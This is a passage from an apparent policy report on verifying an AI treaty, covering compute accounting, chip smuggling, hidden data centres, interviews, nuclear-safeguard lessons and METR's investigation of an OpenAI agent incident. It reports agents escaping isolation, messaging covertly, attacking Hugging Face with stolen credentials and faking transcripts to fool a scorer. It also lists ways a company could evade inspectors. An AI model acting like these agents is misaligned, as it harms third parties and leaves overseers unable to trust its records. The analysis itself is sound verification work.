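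If each of the treaty company's 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could require a second, independent sign before investigating, such as a failed replay of traffic from the same chips in the same hour. Even the two together wouldn't be conclusive, because a single faulty server might cause both.

The checks will deter very little if the company can pass off a violation as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. The draft cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute over ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error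 or malice. It doesn't yet specify the details of those investigations.

Counting faults is only a partial check. Cankaya and colleagues assume roughly one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, the treaty company would have about 48 failures a day, and chance alone would typically move the number up or down by about seven. If the company faked two more each day to explain missing answers, nobody would notice from a single day's count.

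Over 90 days, it would have faked 180 failures on top of an expected 4,320. Chance variation is only about 66 failures, so in principle the extra ones would stand out. But the inspecting party would have to know the normal failure rate to within about 4%, and that rate changes as chips age and the company updates its software.

One reader of the draft objected on similar grounds that a cheater could keep its violations within the normal range of faults, and that inspectors would gradually learn from the false alarms to ignore anomalies. The reader added that no investigation procedure can make up for a detector that raises too many false alarms. This is a serious objection to relying on AI verifiers to spot forbidden uses, because their false-alarm rate against a determined cheater is unknown.

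An agreement could reduce the problem by attaching a modest, automatic consequence to every failure that the company has not explained by a deadline. For example, the inspecting party might be allowed to open ten times as many records from the same machines the following month. This would inconvenience an honest company with a broken disk, but it would make a company that was hiding something much more likely to be caught.

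## Completeness: undeclared runs, repositories and data centres

Taps, meters and memory tests work only on machines that the inspecting party knows about. The treaty company could follow the rules on every monitored cluster and train its forbidden model in a building it never declared. No number of genuine files can prove that no such building exists. The inspecting party therefore needs a total from a source outside the submission, for the same reason that auditors look for missing sales in shipping documents. It can then check whether the declarations add up to that total.

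For AI, the natural total to check declarations against is computing power, because a large training run ties up many chips for weeks. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors check it, partly by rerunning samples of the listed work. The data centre must then show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

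### Adding up the treaty company's operations

At peak speed, the treaty company's 100,000 chips could do 7.8e26 operations in 90 days. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The inspecting party therefore multiplies the ceiling by the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved on average:

unexplained operations = ceiling × utilisation − declared operations

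The company declared 2.0e26 operations, and the treaty's threshold for a single run is 1e26.

| Utilisation | Operations done | Unexplained | Room for an undeclared run above 1e26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7e26 | 0.7e26 | No |
| 38% | 2.95e26 | 0.95e26 | No |
| 40% | 3.1e26 | 1.1e26 | Yes |
| 43% | 3.3e26 | 1.3e26 | Yes |
| 55% | 4.3e26 | 2.3e26 | Yes |

The answer changes at a utilisation of about 38.6%. Meta reported 38 to 43% for different stages of training its largest Llama 3.1 model, a range that includes that threshold. Google reported about 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and ByteDance about 55% for a run on 12,288 chips in 2024. Newer chips and methods have probably changed these figures. They also describe single training runs, whereas the treaty company's fleet would serve customers, run small experiments and stand idle at times as well.

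The ceiling also depends on the number format used in training and on which operations count. An Nvidia H100 does about 1e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but about 2e15 on 8-bit numbers, and some developers already train partly in 8 bits. If the treaty company's chips have the same option, its ceiling doubles. Training programs also sometimes repeat a calculation to save memory, and the treaty has to specify whether the repeat counts. Baker and colleagues discuss how to count duplicated operations.

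Counting chip-hours avoids some of this, because nobody has to estimate the fleet's average utilisation. The fleet has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If nobody can train at more than 55% of peak, a run of 1e26 operations needs at least 50 million of them. The company could show that it did no such run by accounting for all but 50 million chip-hours, including those spent serving customers.

But the company can exaggerate how long its declared work took. Suppose the declared runs used 111 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation, but the company claims they used 139 million at 40%. That frees 28 million chip-hours, enough for another 0.5e26 operations at 50% utilisation. Doing this for two 90-day periods would free enough computing power for a run of 1e26 operations.

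An inspector could time a replay of the declared work, but the company might supply deliberately slow code. An AI verifier could check the code for waste, and power meters or snapshots logged by the chips would narrow the possibilities further. Even so, Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve on a given cluster as an open problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checks on totals alone, such as the operations used to train a model, probably won't be sufficient.

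### Counting the chips

The calculation also assumes that the company has only 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 hidden chips could do 1e26 operations in 90 days, and about 8,000 could do it in a year.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can monitor the supply from the factory. Developers also have less need for one conspicuous building as they get better at spreading a training run over several sites, and the 32,000 chips could sit in seven ordinary-looking ones. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signed messages from servers around the world, which time its replies. However, anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can fake its location.

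American export controls give some idea of how well such tracking would work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have had strong reasons to falsify the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The central estimate is more than six times the treaty company's fleet.

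One of the allegations behind the estimate comes from comparing two sets of records. A press investigation cited by Epoch AI reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The comparison doesn't show where the other roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

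Inspectors can miscount servers if they rely on labels. The US Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes an indictment over about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which allegedly went to China. Fortune (2026) identified the manufacturer as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers before the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a US government inspection, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. They are presumed innocent.

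In written testimony to the US House science committee, Allen cited a December 2024 press report that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines when they learned of an inspection. Checking labels is therefore less reliable than testing whether the servers work. Inspectors could have all the servers perform a new, demanding calculation at the same time. Replicas couldn't do it, and the company couldn't get a few real machines counted repeatedly by moving them from room to room.

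Small purchases are harder to follow. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips, worth about $1.7 million, often as part of large orders covering many products and suppliers. That is far fewer than the 32,000 chips above, but a buyer could split a large purchase across many such orders, and an inspector reading only order totals would miss the chips.

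Public totals are too rough to catch a discrepancy of that size. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from its revenue and approximate prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. A 1% error in that 7 million total would be 70,000 chips. A treaty body would need the manufacturers' records, listing a buyer and delivery address for every chip, and inspectors at the factories to check that the records cover everything made.

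### Records held by cloud providers

Many developers don't own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A cloud provider keeps its own records of what a developer uses or reserves, because it bills by the chip-hour or reserves whole clusters under contract. It also has a commercial reason to keep those records accurate.

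If the treaty company declares 216 million chip-hours and its provider billed it for 260 million, the inspecting party has found 44 million undeclared hours without having to trust or understand the company's code. The inspecting party has to ask every provider, because one that the company failed to mention may hold the only record of the forbidden run. A company could also rent through a subsidiary or a customer that looks unrelated, so the provider has to know who its customers really are.

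A state could have an accurate inventory of every chip on its own territory while its companies train models abroad. American rules generally permit Chinese customers to use chips in other countries over the internet, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves those chips out. To check for such training, the inspecting party would need billing records from third countries, which may not have signed the treaty.

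A cloud provider's bill shows how much computing a customer used, but not what it was for. If customers encrypt their work in protected hardware, the provider may be unable to tell whether they trained a model or ran one. A company with its own data centres has no outside provider to confirm its figures, although it will still have bought chips and electricity from outside suppliers.

### Searching for sites nobody declared

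Large data centres are hard to hide from above. Epoch AI measured the main buildings of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at about 0.07 square kilometres, roughly ten football pitches, and the whole of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 11 square kilometres. Epoch AI's researchers find unknown sites by combining public information. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. 404 Media reports that the researchers also use land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and pictures of cooling equipment.

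The cooling equipment gives a rough idea of a site's power, but according to TechSpot the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. That is good enough to find a giant data centre, but an inspector who can't tell 50,000 chips from 100,000 can't use the picture to check whether a declaration left out 32,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its mapped sites held 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, out of 20.2 million sold through 2025. Much of the other 74% belongs to known companies at sites the researchers haven't mapped, since they looked for the largest first. A secret cluster would not stand out among these unmapped sites, so the search becomes useful for verification only when nearly all the others have been declared and checked.

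National electricity figures are even less precise. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 2.5% of China's average generation, which implies a total of about 1,200 gigawatts. A site with 100,000 H100s would use around 150 megawatts, or about 1/8,000 of that total. Substation records and local grid data would reveal more, but the inspected state controls them, and they wouldn't show a site with its own generators.

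*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a secret site with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable can easily carry, and would occupy roughly 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Once the site was running, the inspecting party would struggle to find it. Even if a compact cluster produced 200 megawatts of heat, a current of 0.17 metres a second would limit the warming to 0.3°C across a ten-metre layer of water, which is within natural variation. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the transformers. That is usually inside the state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

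Construction at sea is easier to spot because only about 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Maintenance would also attract attention. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and many repairs require someone to unplug a part or clean a fibre. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and workers look normal. This is a reason to worry less about undersea sites, but not about hidden sites in general.

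### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, has made the most specific recent estimate of how many chips could stay hidden. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan relies on the United States and China locating each other's chips. Most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through customer records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the plan's text, reports the group's estimate that all but 1.5% of existing chips could be located.

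Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do the treaty's 1e26 operations in under ten days. The AI Futures Project is not very concerned about the remainder, because it calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage over rivals with far more computing power. A hidden 1.5% may be tolerable in an agreement meant to preserve a balance of power but far too much in one that bans a particular kind of model.

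The 98.5% figure still seems optimistic, because the customer records for chips outside the giant data centres can be false. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China make up about 3% of the world's stock, and those chips went to buyers whose names were kept out of the records. Many of these chips may be in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. But the last few per cent are presumably the hardest to trace, since somebody deliberately hid them.

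*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches an even more confident conclusion, that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a secret training operation going across scattered sites. MIRI drafted the agreement it is assessing, so a test by people trying to defeat the methods would be more persuasive.

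### What a computing total can't reveal

Even a perfect inventory of chips would fail to reveal some violations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, which is plenty for a narrow skill, takes about 4.2e19 operations. At 40% utilisation, that is 29 chip-hours out of the fleet's 216 million. Any ordinary error in the accounts would be thousands of times larger and would hide the run.

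The total number of chip operations also does not reveal a decoy repository, because it is the same whichever copy of the code launched the run. A company can delete the records of an embarrassing experiment and enter its chip-hours as a hardware test. Research done on paper or a whiteboard uses no chips, so metering them cannot detect it, even if it produces a training method that halves the computing power needed for the next model. A treaty can ban such a method, but verifiers would need some other way to detect the research behind it.

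Inspectors can look for missing code and experiments by checking whether records from different systems match. Programmers save each change to a repository as a commit, with an author, a time and a hash. A job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, records who started each job, how many chips it used, and often which commit it ran. If the scheduler lists a six-day job on 4,096 chips that ran a commit missing from the submitted repository, the company has to produce that version of the code or explain why it can't.

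Records about staff can also point to undeclared work. If 60 researchers on the payroll have made no commits and started no jobs in a year, they may be managers, or they may be working on systems that the company hasn't declared. Access logs could show them opening files on such a system.

| Check | What it could reveal | How the company could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records against commits | Jobs that ran code missing from the submission | Start the secret jobs outside the scheduler, or record a harmless commit for them |
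| Access logs against declared systems | Staff working on an undeclared system | Give the secret team separate accounts and machines |
| Payroll against commits and jobs | Researchers with no visible output | Invent work under their names, or pay them through another firm |
| Interviews against files | Accounts that conflict with the records or with one another | Coach the staff, or offer only people who know the cover story |
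| Whistleblower reports against declarations | A project that left no trace in the submission | Keep the team small and loyal, or send false tips to waste inspectors' time |

An AI verifier would be very good at the first three comparisons, which involve millions of entries. They are also the easiest for the company to fake, because it controls every system involved. Coding agents could probably fill a decoy repository with years of plausible changes at little cost. If the company has to send hashes as the work happens, it must produce the fake history in real time, and its scheduler records must also match the chip-hours. That is much more work than forging an archive afterwards, but a state might think it worthwhile.

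### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can know about a project that never used the company's official systems. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, each of which could apply to every part of a declaration. Unlike the hardware proposals, these need little new technology. But nobody knows how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they lie.

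A simple model shows why the number matters. If each of *n* insiders independently has a 1% chance of reporting the violation in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does is about 87% with 200 insiders and about 18% with 20. The real chance is probably lower, because the company will choose people it trusts and tell each one only what the job requires. An engineer who prepares a dataset may not know that a treaty forbids the work. The number of insiders may also fall as AI agents take over more research, and an agent that the company controls is unlikely to report the project to an inspector.

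Interviews work better if the inspecting party picks the people from the payroll and speaks to them alone. It can ask several engineers about something the files should record, such as why a run stopped in March and who restarted it. People who did the work will remember different details but broadly the same events. Coached witnesses can agree too closely, or be unable to answer questions they didn't rehearse. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help but warn that they could be abused.

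The main problem in designing a whistleblower programme is protecting the whistleblower. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public channels, so that an employee can report a treaty violation without publishing trade secrets. A law against dismissal would help an employee whose company was breaking the rules without the government's knowledge, but not one whose own government ordered the violation and may treat the report as treason. An employee in the second position needs a way to contact foreign inspectors unobserved, and possibly a way to leave the country with their family.

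An insider's tip is mainly useful because it gives inspectors a starting point that the company didn't choose. If an engineer names a building or a project, inspectors can demand access to it and compare what they find with the declaration, but only if the treaty lets them visit places the company hasn't listed. The tip alone isn't proof, because insiders can be mistaken or malicious.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

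The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with the same gap for decades. It distinguishes between whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is there, and whether it is complete. Before 1991, its routine inspections concentrated on correctness.

Iraq showed that inspectors who check only declared material can miss a secret programme. It had declared nuclear material at its Tuwaitha research centre, and inspectors who visited regularly found that material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq, and its teams uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from another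 site.

Even with those powers, the inspectors didn't find everything. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents that it said he had hidden on a farm. It also admitted to a crash plan, begun after the invasion of Kuwait, to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. His defection led to more information about this plan than four years of unusually intrusive inspections had.

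In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, all in 1990, but the declaration failed a physical test. Freshly separated plutonium contains the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes any americium already present, so the amount that has built up since indicates when the plutonium was separated. IAEA samples pointed to more than one separation, and the waste didn't match the declared plutonium.

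The inspectors could tell that something was missing but not how much. Partly because of American satellite pictures, they asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa is the encouraging case. It joined the treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of enriched uranium, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The IAEA had to establish whether the declared stock was complete. Its inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared this with the declaration. The figures agreed within the uncertainty of the data.

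This was the same kind of calculation as the one for the treaty company's chips, with the same weakness: the state had written the records. But South Africa had given up its weapons voluntarily and invited inspectors to go almost anywhere. Inspectors could also visit the plant, examine the material and question the people who had worked there. A company hiding a forbidden model would allow none of this unless a treaty forced it to.

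After these cases, the IAEA's member states agreed on wider access in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' when they are already on a site. They can also sample surfaces and soil for traces of undeclared work. For a state with only the older kind of full safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes at most, in its annual findings, that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. It considers extending that conclusion to all the state's nuclear material only if the protocol is also in force.

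### How far computing resembles uranium

AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of expensive plants, and a violator needs large quantities of them. Inspectors in both fields rely on totals that are never exact. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The treaty company's utilisation figure has the same problem. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them one by one, whereas plutonium in a processing plant is spread through pipes and tanks.

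The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails because computing leaves less evidence behind. Uranium missing from the accounts must still be somewhere, and handling it leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. In plutonium, the build-up of americium also shows when the material was separated. Chip-hours can't be counted after they have been used. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks exactly like one that answered customers' questions, and nothing in it shows when the training happened. Weights do keep some traces of their training data, but inspectors need the weights to look for those traces, and a company can copy the weights onto a few drives and wipe the machines.

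Chips also have far more innocent uses than enriched uranium, so an inspector who finds an undeclared cluster still has to establish what it was used for. A reconstruction like South Africa's would be much weaker for computing, because no stock of material would remain to compare with the records. The inspecting party would have to start measuring when the treaty takes effect and accept that earlier training may never be accounted for.

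## What outside investigators of AI companies have been able to check

Nobody has yet inspected an AI company under a treaty. The closest practice is for a company to invite outsiders to examine some of its confidential records and publish their conclusions. The most informative recent case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked almost entirely from logs that OpenAI supplied, and used an AI model to read them.

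In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, which can issue commands to a computer, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

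### The terms of access

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

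OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says in its own report that agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and that on July 19 they broke into more of its internal infrastructure. METR examined neither episode. It also agreed not to assess how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier urged that investigations of such incidents cover both questions, which could take weeks or months.

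METR could request records but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. Its main evidence was a set of transcripts, each showing one agent's reasoning, commands and the results of those commands. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but it couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had shut that model down and encrypted it.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits it worried that the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its findings.

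### Most of the logs were missing

METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more when it asked for broader data. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. METR also received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board.

METR checked for missing transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced about a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

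METR could not have learned how many other transcripts existed by reading the first 285 more carefully, but each message without an author was a sign that something was missing. Financial auditors would call this kind of check tracing.

METR had already proposed a broader set of data in early August. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take much longer, so METR went ahead with the data it had and described the gap in its draft. After the tracing test, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI included every transcript from the relevant tests and dates that mentioned the message board's location. METR sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author or source of six more.

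METR concludes that the agents in its final set of about 1,300 transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker conclusion. One of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent missing from the set, which is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with missing agents having written up to about 4.7% of messages, or about 3,000 of the roughly 63,000 that weren't parts of files. The simple search rule makes a gap that large less likely, provided OpenAI applied it to all its transcripts.

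The test couldn't find agents that communicated only by other routes. Some agents passed files through outside services or Hugging Face datasets. METR's searches suggest these routes carried a small minority of the communication. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the package server, a figure METR found plausible but didn't investigate carefully.

A dishonest company could also have passed the test, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. If OpenAI had deleted an agent's transcript and all of that agent's messages, every remaining message would still have had an author. OpenAI seems unlikely to have done this, since it volunteered for the investigation and twice invited METR back to see more, but the treaty company would have a much stronger motive to delete records.

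### Genuine logs of commands that never ran

The agents themselves had developed ways to falsify their logs, because they believed an automatic scorer would read the transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. METR found at least 96 falsified transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden program had intercepted the command and returned that instead.

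OpenAI's systems recorded these transcripts during the real runs, so they were authentic, but parts of them were inaccurate. Hashing each line as the system wrote it would have preserved the false lines along with the true ones. After this case, any future inspection also has to consider that an AI agent helping to run a company's training could falsify the logs without any employee knowing, and that the company would then submit them in good faith.

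All the faked commands METR found were small, obvious experiments. METR can't rule out subtler ones, partly because an early search for deceptive behaviour missed the faking altogether and a later, dedicated search missed some examples.

The transcripts also had accidental gaps. The agents' machines sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. The resets didn't affect the message board, so METR could see that something was missing. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also end too early, and METR believes that the final set captures a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

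METR had less assurance that the board itself was intact. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran the package server, and they could have used those rights to edit or delete old messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR found that agents had tried and failed to do this in the period it examined, but it had no transcripts from July 19. If the server had sent an outsider a hash of the board every hour, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed earlier messages.

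METR found some evidence that the transcripts were authentic. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated when each action happened from clock readings the agents had come across, for example in a website's reply. It then asked OpenAI for the recorded times of 20 actions, and its estimates matched OpenAI's times to within a few minutes. Faking a transcript would require inventing clock readings that agreed with one another and with OpenAI's other records, which would be tedious but probably not difficult for a company with good coding agents.

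### An AI reader from the company under investigation

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people couldn't have read them in six days. METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents traced the messages to their authors, searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

This investigation is the closest anyone has come to using an AI verifier on a leading developer's confidential logs. But a rival state would not accept the model, because OpenAI built and ran it and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but says it might have missed a lie.

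The model made many ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

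METR's researchers caught these errors by reading the model's work and checking samples against the transcripts. A sealed AI verifier that returns only one word would give the inspecting party nothing to check. In Rowstron's prototype, such errors would appear in the detailed reasoning, which only the company can decrypt.

The researchers could also ask for more transcripts. Their questions about how OpenAI had selected the transcripts helped raise coverage from roughly 30% of the attack-related activity to over 90% of all activity on the board. An AI verifier that can open only the files on the company's list could report that it found no author for some messages, but someone outside the sealed environment would have to obtain the missing transcripts.

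### Comparison with records held by Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, August 26. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's was 37 pages long and METR's was 91. The reports aren't independent checks on each other, because METR's work informed OpenAI's report, and METR didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same joint report on a different website, so it isn't a third account.

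OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh package server on July 6 erased all the messages on an earlier board. In its own report, OpenAI says that it took the old server offline on July 5 and preserved its storage. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty, but then the older messages may still exist. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

The best independent evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents four days later, so it had no chance to influence the account.

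The two companies' separately kept records then matched on details that would be very unlikely to agree by chance. OpenAI reports that on July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting their theft. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

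Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. It recovered them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform's logs. OpenAI had disclosed its models' role by then, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, so the timeline, unlike the first announcement, could have drawn on OpenAI's account.

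Hugging Face's records were better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. The company believed the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack, but it confirmed from the transcripts that the agents lost access on July 13, the day Hugging Face says it shut them out. A stronger test would be to pick 300 of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded at random and look for them in OpenAI's transcripts. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts behind 1% of those 17,600 actions, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. OpenAI couldn't avoid detection by deleting its own copy of the messages.

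That test would work only because the agents attacked somebody who kept logs. If the treaty company trains a forbidden model inside its own data centre, there is no victim with a second set of records to compare with the company's.

In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was also helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. CrowdStrike is well qualified to examine such evidence, but OpenAI retained it to assist its lawyers, and the account of its role comes from OpenAI. Outsiders therefore have much less to assess than they do with METR's report, which describes at length its data, its methods and the faults in both.

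For METR's investigation, the four properties come out as follows:

| Property | What METR tested | What it took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether agents had edited or deleted messages or transcripts, as far as the transcripts showed | That nobody at OpenAI had changed the files, and that agents hadn't altered the board on July 19 |
| Authenticity | Whether messages matched actions in the transcripts, and whether estimated times matched OpenAI's | That both the messages and the transcripts came from the real runs |
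| Accuracy | Whether agents had faked commands or results | That it hadn't missed subtler or larger fakes |
| Completeness | Whether messages picked at random had an author among the transcripts | That OpenAI hadn't removed messages and transcripts together, and that little of importance happened on other channels |

### Four levels of assurance

METR's access depended on a one-off agreement with OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access this way, through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show how far an auditor had relied on the company's own claims.

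| Level | Typical work | Deception it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing a model from outside, with some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Undeclared training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
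| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and training data and continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, and collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Entirely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

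METR's investigation doesn't exactly match any level, because it examined one incident and not a company's general practices. METR drew its conclusions mainly from direct evidence, as AAL-2 requires, but the investigation lasted days instead of months. Like an AAL-2 auditor, METR relied on the company not to actively deceive it.

At AAL-2, auditors would also check that the model they examined is the one in use, partly by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' behaviour. This comparison could catch a careless substitution, but not a model trained to imitate another's signature. AAL-3 adds detailed records of computing use, which should reveal any large undeclared training run. Its auditors could examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company would pay them. Even at this level, Brundage and colleagues assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least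 one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 drops the assumption that the company is cooperating. Brundage and colleagues describe it as "treaty-grade", and have in mind agreements such as one between the United States and China on AI safety standards. It would require:

- tamper-evident logs across all the company's infrastructure, produced by open-source software that researchers have mathematically verified;
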